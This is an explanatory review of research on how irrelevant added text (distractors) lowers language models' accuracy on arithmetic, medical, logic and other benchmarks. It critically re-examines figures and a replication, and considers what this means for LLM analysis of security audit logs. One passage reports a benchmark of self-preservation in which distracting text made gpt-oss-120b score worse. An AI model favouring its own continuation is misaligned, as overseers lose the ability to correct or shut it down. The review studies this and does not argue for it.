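# How irrelevant information degrades language model reasoning, and what this means for investigating security logs

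## What is a distractor, and how is its effect measured?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Such a model can solve a problem correctly and then fail on the same problem once someone has added irrelevant material to it. School arithmetic gives the plainest cases:

> Without the clause: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday. How many kiwis does he have?
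>
> With the clause: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

The answer to both versions is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which introduced a set of such problems, includes two models' worked answers to the longer version. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185.

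The clause about size is a distractor, which is text added to a model's input that does not change the correct answer and contains no instruction to the model. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) named the weakness distractibility in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*.

Readers can sometimes disagree about whether a clause changes the answer. In another *GSM-Symbolic* problem, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The problem asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation and is $60. Two OpenAI models subtract the donated goods and answer $39, but a careful person might also think the question is about the remaining goods. Ambiguous wording may therefore cause some of the errors that such tests record.

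### How a model takes in text

Models process text in tokens, units that are often a short word or part of a word. Computer logs take many tokens because they are full of file paths and identifiers. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a security benchmark in which 400 lines of preprocessed log come to between 100,000 and 128,000 tokens, or roughly 250 to 320 tokens a line. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports that context windows have grown from 4,000 tokens to over a million.

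To compute the next token, a model weighs the earlier ones using a mechanism called attention. Each earlier token gets a score for how well it matches what the model is computing at that step, and the scores are converted into weights that sum to one. Any weight that goes to added text is therefore taken from the rest. How much the evidence loses depends on the scores. Liu (2026) points out in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that a thousand tokens unlike the evidence may take very little of its weight, while a handful of near copies can halve it.

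A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. These steps become part of the text the model attends to. o1-mini, one of the two models that answered 185, is an early reasoning model.

### Four kinds of added material

The mildest kind of distractor is meaningless filler. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives a problem in which x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. A model asked for x3 answers 146. When 25,000 spaces separate the problem from the question, the model still restates every condition correctly and works out that x2 is 100, but then concludes that x3 cannot be found because the value of x2 is missing. Gao and colleagues use words as filler, repeating a few trivial remarks about the colour of the grass and the sky until the input is long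 enough.

Random text is real prose that has nothing to do with the question. Gao and colleagues take arbitrary passages from Wikipedia. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) uses either an unrelated document or an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot.

The kiwi clause is a third kind of distractor, on-topic text that the solution doesn't need. Such text concerns the same people and objects as the problem and often supplies a number. In another example from *GSM-Symbolic*, a shopper's bill comes to $291, and the problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview takes the 10% off and answers $261.90.

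Hard negatives resemble the question or the evidence in topic or wording but do not help answer the question. Gao and colleagues search Wikipedia by keyword for each question, then use a second language model to discard every passage that contains the answer in any form. Lee and colleagues have a language model write a hard negative for each question. The line between hard negatives and inert text is not sharp, but as a rule of thumb, an inert clause is part of the problem and can prompt an unnecessary calculation, while a hard negative appears alongside the evidence and can be mistaken for it.

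Instructions to the model, such as a planted order to disregard the user's request, are not distractors in this sense. Fabricated evidence is not a distractor either, because a false statement about the matter in question changes which answer the input supports.

The second exclusion matters when comparing figures across papers. Liu hid a sentence giving an object's "secret code" in a longer text and asked for the code. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 97 to 100% when no other sentence gave the same object a different code, and 25 to 52% when at least one did. Liu tested five small models on one artificial task, so these figures may not carry over to large models. Yet *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) uses "hard negative" for decoy sentences that copy the phrasing of the target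 fact but each state a different value. Two papers that both report the effect of hard negatives may therefore have measured different things.

### The same question, clean and noisy

To find out what a distractor does, researchers give a model the same question twice, once clean and once with the added material. Ghaffari and colleagues write the loss as

P(N) = A(N₀) − A(N),

where A(N₀) is the accuracy on the short original of N₀ tokens and A(N) is the accuracy after padding to N tokens in a way that preserves the answer. Lee and colleagues run eleven existing test sets in four settings each: clean, with a random document, with a random conversation, and with a hard negative. They also filter out distractors that happen to help, which removed 2.7% of the data and left 2,766 examples per setting.

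Using the same questions matters because questions differ in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the situation to exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The ten-point gap is more informative if both students took the same exam. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test. If the results are not paired by question, the models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points. Models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and averaging several runs as well as pairing lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. The same logic applies to one model under two conditions.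 *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise recommends testing the differences question by question instead of comparing two averages.

Small drops in accuracy can easily be noise. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined another claim from *GSM-Symbolic*, that changing the names and numbers in familiar problems makes models do worse. It found a statistically significant effect in only 8 of 20 models when they were analyzed individually. Those changes didn't involve distractors, and the losses on the kiwi-type problems are far larger, but the same caution applies to any distractor result of a few points.

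A paired comparison of clean and noisy inputs cannot separate the effect of noise from the effect of length, because adding text increases both. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, controls for length by using each document twice, as a hard negative for one question and as random text for another. The two sets of distractors therefore have the same origin and nearly the same length (medians of 84 and 86 pages when there are two distractors). The document with the answer also stays at the same place in the input for every model. Any remaining gap between the two sets comes mainly from how closely the distractors resemble the topic. Du and colleagues instead isolate the effect of length by keeping the evidence and question identical while increasing the filler between them.

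### Points and percentages

Suppose a model answers 90% of the clean questions correctly and 72% of the noisy ones. Its accuracy has fallen by 18 percentage points, which is 20% of its original accuracy. A weaker model that falls from 30% to 12% also loses 18 points, but that is 60% of its original accuracy. Papers report either figure, often marked only with a percent sign. Some report the ratio of noisy to clean accuracy, which would be 0.8 for the stronger model and 0.4 for the weaker.

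Measuring the drop in percent instead of points can change which model appears to be affected more. With hard negatives, the average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the tests of Lee and colleagues falls from 77.8 to 48.0, a drop of 29.8 points or 38.3%. The average score of a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, falls from 32.4 to 6.3, a drop of 26.1 points or 80.6%. The paper's headline figure of a drop of "up to 80%" comes from this smaller model.

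The averaging method further inflates the headline loss of 80%. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single score near zero pulls down sharply, and the small model scored 0.8 on one of the eleven tests. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a relative loss of about 45%, which is still severe.

*GSM-Symbolic* reports a drop of "over 65%" for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, measured in percentage points. The model scored 83.7% on the original school problems and 18.0% on problems with an added clause that didn't affect the answer, a relative loss of about 78%. But the clauses appeared in reworded versions of the problems. The model scored 80.7% on those versions without the clauses, so the drop from that closer baseline is 62.7 points.

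Gains from removing distractors are ambiguous in the same way. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), Anthropic's small model Haiku's score on a long-input test rose from 0.196 to 0.279 when three quarters of the input, all of it distractors, was removed. That is a relative gain of 42% or an absolute gain of about 8 points, and the model still fails most of the test.

### What a security investigator reads

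Security teams work from alerts, which are warnings from automatic detectors. Most alerts are false, so analysts have to decide which ones correspond to a real attack, a task called alert triage. They use audit logs both for triage and for working out afterwards what an intruder did. In these logs, the operating system records what each process on a machine reads, writes and executes, and which network connections it makes or receives.

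Security logs are enormous, and very little of the activity in them is malicious. In one test case that Anand and colleagues recorded on their own machines, five minutes of activity containing a single attack produced 1,229,728 lines of raw log. Preprocessing cut this to 5,198 lines, each naming an actor, an action and the object acted on. This is still too long for many context windows, so the benchmark splits the log into chunks of consecutive lines and gives the model each chunk in a separate call. At 400 lines a chunk, the five minutes take 13 calls. Each of the benchmark's 51 cases contains between zero and nine true attack instances. In every case, an alert is assumed to have already pointed the investigator to a short stretch of log, so malicious activity will make up an even smaller share of an organization's full logs.

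When a model searches security logs for an attack, the benign lines are naturally occurring distractors. Most are comparable to random text, but some are closer to hard negatives, because an administrator logging in to another machine leaves much the same traces as an intruder doing so.

Accuracy is of little use with such data, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right about almost every line. Three other measures are more useful. The true positive rate is the share of real attack items that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks, so when it is low, analysts spend much of their time on false alarms. The counts below come from experiments by Anand and colleagues on logs from a public dataset of DARPA, the US defence research agency. They are for two models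 that were among the largest at the time and have since been superseded. "Lateral movement" means that an intruder moves from one machine to another.

| Model and task | Attacks found | False alarms | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, alert triage | 5 of 5 | 12 in 145 chunks | 100% | 8.3% | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, alert triage | 5 of 5 | 116 in 145 chunks | 100% | 80% | 5 of 121 (4%) |
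| Gemini 2.5 Pro, lateral movement | 6 of 19 | 33 in 61,121 lines | 32% | 0.05% | 6 of 39 (15%) |

The perfect true positive rates in alert triage are easy to misread because the benchmark counts an attack as found if the model flags any chunk of that case, but counts false alarms chunk by chunk. The five attack cases have between three and seven chunks each, so a program that flagged 80% of chunks at random would find all five attacks about 99 times in 100. Gemini's perfect score is therefore almost no evidence that it can recognize an attack. GPT-5 reached the same score while flagging far fewer benign chunks, which random flagging would rarely achieve.

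In the search for lateral movement, false alarms outnumber true finds by more than five to one, even with a false positive rate of only 0.05%, because the log contains so many benign lines. Unlike the two rates, precision depends on how many benign lines there are. If the log held twice as many and both rates stayed the same, Gemini would raise 66 false alarms for its six true finds, and its precision would fall from 15% to 8%.

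## How much does an added irrelevant sentence lower accuracy?

Shi and colleagues published the first systematic figures in 2023. When they added one irrelevant sentence to school word problems, an OpenAI model's accuracy fell from 95% to 72%. Later tests used more distractors, or clauses that fit the story better, and reported larger losses. The best known of those losses is now disputed. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the loss almost disappears when the test leaves out clauses that a solver might reasonably act on.

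### One sentence from a template

Shi and colleagues picked 100 problems that take two to seven steps from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. They called their test GSM-IC, for "irrelevant context". In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, and the model must work out how many more she should buy. They inserted an extra sentence, made by filling the blanks in a template, just before the question.

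The researchers varied three things in that sentence:

- **Topic.** An on-topic sentence says that somebody rides a certain number of kilometres to the bus station every day. An off-topic sentence gives somebody's shoe size.
- **Name.** The somebody is either connected to a person in the problem, like Jeanne's neighbour, or a stranger such as Ada.
- **Number.** The figure is either within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution, or well outside that range.

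The combinations came to 58,052 problems. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not change the answer, then tested a random sample of 4,000 problems.

Each prompt gave one solved example before the problem. When the example showed its solution step by step, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 fell from 95.0% without the irrelevant sentence to 72.4% with it. When the example first broke its problem into smaller questions, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 77.5%. When the example was a short computer program, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 54.4%. The accuracy of a second OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, fell from 80.0% to 68.4% with the step-by-step example.

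The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy code-davinci-002 lost when the extra sentence was on topic, used a connected name or contained a number of similar size.

| Style of the solved example | On-topic rather than off-topic | Connected name rather than a stranger's | Similar number rather than a very different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 17.6 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Smaller questions first | 12.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
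| Computer program | 19.4 | 7.7 | 0.2 |

Whether the added sentence was on topic affected accuracy most, by a wide margin. The size of the number in it hardly mattered, which is a little surprising, since a shoe size of 5,000 should be easy to dismiss. The pattern is weaker in text-davinci-003. With the step-by-step example, an on-topic sentence lowered that model's accuracy by 9.6 points more than an off-topic one did, but the difference was only 1.5 points when the example began with smaller questions.

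Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 problems a model solved in every version they tested, about 40 versions per problem. The count was 6 with the step-by-step example and 18 with smaller questions first, so most problems had at least one added sentence that led to a wrong answer. The count is a poor measure of how often a model fails, because it drops as more versions are tested. A model with an independent 98% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 less than half the time.

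The choice of problems probably exaggerates the loss somewhat. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. The step-by-step prompt scored 95% on these problems, compared with 60.3% on an ordinary sample of GSM8K. The model must have only narrowly solved some of the chosen problems, and almost any change of wording would have made it fail a few of them.

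The wrong answers were of two kinds, which show that a distractor can spoil a calculation whether or not the model uses its content. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The extra sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With the smaller-questions prompt, the model took the 10 months to be Maria's own schedule and arrived at $960. With the step-by-step prompt, it didn't use the 10 but multiplied $8 by 12 to get $96.

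The GSM-IC sentences are also rather easy to spot. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, point out that many of them introduce a new character with no connection to the question. They instead had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, write clauses about things already in the story. In a problem about eating large and small pizzas, the added clause gives the number of slices in a medium pizza. Meta's Llama2-7B scored 62.0% on the original GSM8K problems, 56.3% on an earlier set with clauses about things like the humidity in a pet shop, and 40.2% on the new set. This fits the finding that on-topic sentences do more harm, but the scores come from one small, old model, and no human checked the clauses.

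### More distractors and longer solutions

Tests that add one irrelevant sentence to each problem cannot show how errors increase with the number of distractors. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test that controls this number exactly. Each problem begins as a graph whose nodes are quantities, where an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first. A program picks a path through the graph as the solution and then attaches extra nodes as distractors. Arrows can lead from the solution to an extra node but never back, so the extra nodes cannot affect the answer. The program then turns the graph into sentences and shuffles them.

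In one of the resulting problems, Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of meat markets at Arts Campus. The answer is 16, which the benchmark records as 1, the remainder after dividing by 5. The problem also includes two distractor sentences. One gives the number of T&T supermarkets on another campus, and the other defines a number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of all three quantities in the solution.

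GSM-DC scores each solution in three ways:

- **Path accuracy** requires that the solution use every quantity it needs and no others.
- **Step accuracy** requires, in addition, that every calculation be right.
- **Answer accuracy** looks only at the final number.

Yang, Huang and colleagues tested six models on problems that take two to five steps, with between 1 and 15 distractors. They used 100 problems for each combination of steps and distractors. On five-step problems, increasing the distractors from one to fifteen lowered the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta from 43% to 19% and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 26% to 2%. The losses were smaller on shorter problems.

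These figures overstate the harm. A model fails on path and step accuracy even if it works out an unnecessary quantity correctly, ignores the result and still gives the right answer, which wastes effort but misleads no one. Answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high, although with only five possible remainders, a blind guess is right one time in five. Part of the fall may also come from the added length.

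Yang, Huang and colleagues summarize the growth in errors as a power law,

E(m) ∝ m^δ,

where E is the error rate, m is the number of distractors, and δ measures how sensitive the model is to them. For Grok-3-Beta they report a δ of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. The larger value does not fit the step scores. With δ at 0.49, going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8. But Grok's error rate on five-step problems was already 57% with one distractor, and it cannot rise above 100%. It actually rose to 81%, a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.13. The fit may rest on a different score or a narrower range. Either way, the formula is no basis for predicting what a hundred distractors would do.

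In a further experiment, Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, was trained only on problems without distractors. On new problems of similar length, it got every step right 82.0% of the time without distractors and 35.9% of the time with them. A version trained on heavily distracting problems lost only about 4 percentage points when distractors were added.

### Clauses that seem to matter

*GSM-Symbolic* adds clauses about the objects in the question, which are harder to dismiss than a sentence about a neighbour's bus ride. The example of the smaller-than-average kiwis comes from this set of problems, called GSM-NoOp because the added clause calls for no operation. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 94.9% on reworded GSM8K problems and 63.0% on problems with such a clause. Relative to the original GSM8K problems, GPT-4o-mini lost 40.0 points, o1-mini lost 29.1, and o1-preview lost 17.5, the smallest loss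 of any model in the comparison.

*GSM-Symbolic* also notes that newer models declined more than older ones. This is true in percentage points, but the older models started with lower accuracy. Mistral-7B-v0.1 dropped by 28 points, from 44.5% to 16.2%, while Microsoft's newer Phi-3-medium dropped by 58 points, from 87.3% to 29.4%. Each lost about two thirds of its original accuracy.

According to the paper, accuracy drops because models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Training problems rarely contain unnecessary information, and those that mention a discount usually require multiplication. A model that has learned this association will multiply whenever a discount appears, whatever the sentence says about it.

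To test the explanation, the researchers changed the eight solved examples that the model sees before each question. In one version, all eight were the test problem with different numbers and without the added clause, so the model saw the correct steps eight times. Phi-3-medium barely improved, from 29.4% to 30.2%, and Llama3-8B went from 18.6% to 19.6%. In another version, the examples were different problems that contained irrelevant clauses, with solutions that ignored them. Phi-3-medium scored 22.6% and Llama3-8B scored 19.2%.

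Two weaker models, by contrast, improved greatly when given eight solved versions of the same problem. Google's Gemma-2B rose from 4.7% to 48.3% and Mistral-7B-v0.1 from 16.2% to 62.5%, both well above their scores on the original problems without the distracting clause. They probably copied the steps from the examples and put in the new numbers, which gives the right answer because the examples don't mention the clause. That is pattern matching, and here it helped the models. The stronger models seem to have gone wrong because they took account of the clause, so pattern matching is at best an incomplete explanation of the errors.

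The questions are also less varied than their number suggests. *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations*, a statistical critique of the paper, describes GSM-NoOp as 50 sets of 100 questions. All 50 sets come from the same 100 templates, so one badly worded clause could cause errors in dozens of questions.

### The 2026 replication

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reran the test in March 2026 with the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper appeared and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, whose researchers wrote most of the original paper, never released the questions with added clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote a new clause for each of 1,000 reworded problems, using the published examples as a guide to style. Of the resulting questions, 945 were usable. On these, accuracy fell by almost exactly as much as in the original paper.

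Opus 4.6 itself and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then audited the 945 clauses, labelling each as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. The main analysis kept only the 117 clauses (12.4%) that GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant. On these 117 problems, the three models' accuracy was 0 to 2 points lower than on clean problems, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The post concludes that the models made a sensible inference. People who set problems don't usually mention that some of the fruit is unusually small unless they want the solver to use that detail. If the remark might be an instruction to leave out the small fruit, then subtracting it is a reasonable reading of an unclear question and is weak evidence about the models' ability to reason.

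Independent evidence supports the idea that supposedly irrelevant clauses are often relevant. Yang, Li and colleagues give examples in which GPT-3.5-turbo tried to write an irrelevant clause and failed. In one, Betty needs $5 more for a wallet, and the added clause says that her grandparents later gave her another $2. She then needs only $3, so a test that still expected $5 would mark the right answer as wrong. The checking was also unreliable. One published explanation, for a problem about lottery tickets with a 10% service fee, discusses a three-digit serial number that does not appear in the problem.

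### How far to trust the audit

The weak point of the replication is that it relied on language models to classify clauses as irrelevant. If a certain kind of clause tends to make models do an unnecessary calculation, a model auditing the clauses may do the same calculation and therefore label the clause ambiguous. The audit would then remove exactly the clauses on which models fail, even if people found them clear, and the remaining problems would show no loss of accuracy.

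The published examples suggest that something like this happened in at least some cases. The audit was right to remove a clause saying that several of a player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, since that could well change the total. But it also removed a clause saying that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, and another saying that bags had held 8 kilograms the previous season. A careful person could easily ignore either when the question is about the present. A clause about three days of unpaid leave in February passed the audit because the question concerned a later period, and by the same reasoning the other two should have passed. Old prices also misled o1-preview in the problem about the $291 bill.

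The two auditors did not agree well either. Opus 4.6 kept about 36% of the clauses, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The post reports a kappa of 0.32 for their labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This low value may matter less than it seems. If it measures agreement on whether to keep or remove each clause, Opus must also have kept about 102 of the 117 that GPT-5.5 kept, and the disagreement would be mostly about how strict to be. The post also reports that the losses were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection, so the result does not depend on using the stricter one. However, Opus wrote the clauses, helped to audit them and was then tested on them, so its good score on the clauses it approved is rather weak evidence.

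The replication's audited set has only 117 questions, so a real loss of a few points would be hard to tell from zero. Two points is only two or three questions. A loss of 32 points, as in the original result for GPT-4o, would be about 37 questions, too many to miss.

Ambiguity doesn't explain the older results on GSM-IC. No sensible reader would think that Ada's shoe size affects how many tickets Jeanne needs, yet code-davinci-002 scored only 80.7% on problems with off-topic sentences, compared with 95.0% on the clean problems. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall score only from 72.4% to 77.8%. The results with the second set of examples in *GSM-Symbolic* are also hard to explain by ambiguity. A solver who has just seen eight problems in which such remarks don't matter has good reason to ignore the remark in the ninth, but Phi-3-medium and Llama3-8B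 did no better after seeing those examples.

Models up to about 2024 were probably distractible, and GPT-4o's 32-point loss probably reflects both this weakness and unclear questions, in unknown proportions. For newer models, the replication is good evidence that a plainly irrelevant clause lowers accuracy only slightly in school arithmetic. It doesn't show how the 828 clauses that GPT-5.5 rejected would affect accuracy. People could resolve much of this uncertainty by judging those clauses, or by solving the problems, without knowing how the models had done. Apple could help by releasing the original questions.

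### Nobody chooses log lines for relevance

Even if the replication is entirely right about arithmetic, its defence of the models does not apply to security logs, because it depends on a person having chosen what to include. A word problem's author wants the solver to reach an answer, so each sentence probably has a purpose, whereas the operating system records a log line whether or not it relates to an attack.

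A model that treats a line as significant because it is present will therefore try to fit ordinary events into the story of an intrusion, producing false alarms or a mistaken account of what the intruder did. Asking a model to find the attack in a stretch of log can make this worse, because it implies that there is one, although most stretches contain none. An intruder can also cause some of the lines to appear.

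None of the arithmetic tests shows that models carry this habit over to logs. A capable model may well treat schoolbook problems differently from machine output, but a good score on audited arithmetic is no evidence that it does. The audit removed most of the cases in which a model has to decide for itself whether a remark matters. The unaudited clauses may be a more informative test for an investigator, because many log lines look as though they might matter and nobody removes them beforehand.

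### Medical questions and chains of rules

*Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models outside arithmetic, on 2,904 multiple-choice questions that neurosurgeons use to prepare for board examinations. For each question, the researchers took a medical term from one of the wrong answers and had GPT-4o write a sentence that used it in a non-medical sense. For example, if "cancer" was among the wrong answers, the case description might mention that the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer.

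Every model lost accuracy. General-purpose models with public weights lost between 5.6% and 20.4%, and proprietary models lost between 1.4% and 6.7%. These are probably percentage points, because the paper's chart draws each loss as a slice of the model's clean score. Six models passed the examination on the clean questions, but one of them failed once the sentences were added. Models with higher clean scores generally lost less, with a rank correlation of −0.66.

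Ambiguity is an unlikely explanation for these losses, because nobody writing a neurosurgery question would expect a zodiac sign to affect the diagnosis. But each added sentence contains a word from one of the wrong answers, which makes it close to a hard negative. The losses may therefore reflect word matching more than a general difficulty with irrelevant text. Vishwanath and colleagues tested only this kind of distractor. Real patient notes contain copied passages, digressions and transcription errors, which could lower accuracy by a larger or smaller amount.

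A test built from abstract rules shows much smaller effects. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 models with public weights on a chain of four rules of the form "if A then B", with random made-up names for A and B. The prompt states that the first item is true, and the model must say whether the last one is. Between 1 and 128 irrelevant rules about other made-up names surround the chain. Each model had 20 attempts at each number of irrelevant rules, and for most models the test stopped when accuracy fell below 95%.

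Nine of the 16 models never fell below 95% accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the small reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B were still at 100% with 128 irrelevant rules. But Llama-3.1-8B dropped to 90% with 32 irrelevant rules, three models scored 80% with 128, and the reasoning model deepseek-r1:14b fell to 65% with 64. Deepseek-r1:14b gave 13 right answers out of 20, so its true rate could be anywhere from roughly 43% to 82%. One of its seven misses was a reply that the scoring program could not read.

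A model could get one of these perfect scores without reading the rules, because the correct answer in this part of the test is always "True". In another part, Islam and colleagues added a statement contradicting one of the rules' consequences, so that the expected answer was "Indeterminate". All seven models trained to answer directly, without long reasoning, scored at or near zero, mostly because they still answered "True". Their good results with irrelevant rules are therefore weak evidence that they can ignore noise. The results for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B are more convincing, since these models noticed the contradiction in 73% and 43% of cases respectively.

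Fifteen distractors in GSM-DC coincided with a large loss of accuracy, while 128 irrelevant rules made little difference to several much smaller models. The two tests use different models and scoring, and a correct answer in GSM-DC is a flawless written solution, while in the rule test it is one word. The distractors also differ in how closely they are tied to the solution, which fits the other results. The extra rules share no names with the chain, so a model can find the relevant ones by following the names. In GSM-DC, the distractors refer to the same supermarkets and campuses as the solution, and some are calculated from it. If this explains the gap, a model could find it easier to handle a log with thousands of lines about unrelated programs than one with a few dozen lines that mention the same process, user account or file as the attack.

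## Does longer reasoning help a model ignore irrelevant passages?

A reasoning model can use its intermediate steps to identify and discard an irrelevant passage, but it can also keep returning to the passage until it finds a use for it. Experiments have found models doing both. At least one reasoning model performed well despite large amounts of plainly unrelated text. When the added text resembles the question, though, a model's longest answers tend to be its worst, and it is only partly clear whether the length causes the errors.

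### Filling the context window with unrelated text

In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher followed GSM8K problems with unrelated documents that filled up to 90% of the model's context window. The documents were Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles, and the prompt introduced them as context that the model "may find useful". Across the ten models tested this way, scores fell by 55.9% on average. GPT-4o's score fell by 62.5%, but the reasoning model o1-preview's fell by only 3.6%.

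These figures are almost certainly percentage points, although Chatziveroglou and colleagues describe them as percentage differences in the number of correct answers. Each test used 56 problems, and every loss is close to a multiple of 1/56. Llama-3.1-8B gave no answer to any of the padded problems, which would be a relative loss of 100%, but its listed loss is 75%. So o1-preview solved 2 fewer problems with padding than without it, and GPT-4o solved 35 fewer. The researchers drew new problems for each test and ran most tests only once, so a loss of two problems means very little. The gap between 2 and 35 is far too large to be explained by which problems were drawn.

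It is less clear what o1-preview was better at. With the unrelated documents, models gave no answer about 30% of the time. In one transcript, a model that had to work out how many apps Travis has on his tablet instead recited facts about a US military medal and the International Date Line. It had lost track of the question, which came before all the documents, rather than mistaken a distractor for evidence. The result therefore shows that o1-preview could keep track of a question across a lot of text, but is weaker evidence that it could judge relevance. Another test added a few sentences of background about the people in the problem. GPT-4o did no worse and o1-preview solved two fewer problems, though the additions were mild and each model wrote its own.

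The Decoder's news report on the experiment, *Irrelevant input causes LLM failures*, suggests that o1-preview may have done well because OpenAI had tuned it for mathematics. The experiment can't rule this out, because every problem was arithmetic and it tested no other reasoning model.

### Seven reasoning models on eleven tests

NoisyBench, the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, is much broader. All seven models tested reason before answering, so the results can show how much distractors hurt such models, but not whether the same models would do better or worse without reasoning. Three of the eleven test sets contain questions about retrieved documents, and three test logic, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Another three concern alignment. Two of these contain questions about the model itself, and the third, BBQ, tests whether it relies on social stereotypes. In the last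 two sets, the model uses software tools to serve customers of a shop or an airline. Outside the mathematics test, most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens.

The table shows how much of its clean average each of four models lost. The first figure is the published loss, which uses the harmonic mean of eleven scores. The figure in brackets uses their arithmetic mean.

| Model | Random documents | Random conversation | Hard negative |
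|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% (7.5%) | 19.6% (16.1%) | 38.3% (28.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% (15.2%) | 17.9% (13.2%) | 34.2% (24.7%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% (13.0%) | 23.8% (19.0%) | 30.3% (20.6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% (25.4%) | 29.2% (23.3%) | 80.6% (44.7%) |

The harmonic mean exaggerates how much the small model in the last row lost with random documents, as it does with the headline loss of 80%. Most of the published 64% loss comes from the shop test, where the model's score fell from an already low 10.2 to 1.7. The shop and airline tests also credit a task only if every one of several attempts succeeds, which pushes low scores even lower.

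Averages of either kind also hide how uneven the losses were. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost between 33 and 51 points on five of the tests and less than 15 on each of the other six. Its score in competition mathematics fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. On MultihopRAG, one of the document tests, its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 77.0 to 72.4. Larger models from the same family generally lost less, but in a comparison of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the two largest did about equally well.

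Lee and colleagues also argue that random text alone is enough to undermine a model's alignment. They cite drops on BBQ from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1, but their results table lists both lower scores under hard negatives. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. A test of self-preservation supports the argument better. Random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on it from 84.7 to 49.5, though Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 5 points.

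### Some of the hard negatives supply false evidence

BBQ questions are about people in a short description, and in the published examples the right answer is that the question can't be answered from the description. In one example, Noor and Miguel refuse to sign a school permission slip, and the question is who "strictly obeys their husband". A model answered correctly when given only the description. The hard negative added stories about the same people. The model wrote in its reasoning that Noor listens to her husband and accepts his view in one of these stories, so it answered "Noor".

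That answer is reasonable if the stories count as evidence. The prompt may even have encouraged the model to treat them that way, because the model's reasoning on the clean version refers to an instruction that each document supports one of the options. A story that supports a wrong answer is fabricated evidence, so it doesn't meet the definition of a distractor.

To prevent this, Lee and colleagues told the model that wrote the passages to leave the right answer unchanged, then had a model check the results. They described a distractor to the checking model as an "incorrect option" and asked whether it was factually false and belonged to the same category as the right answer. Those checks make sense for the wrong choices in a multiple-choice test, but they would not reliably catch a long story that makes a wrong choice look right.

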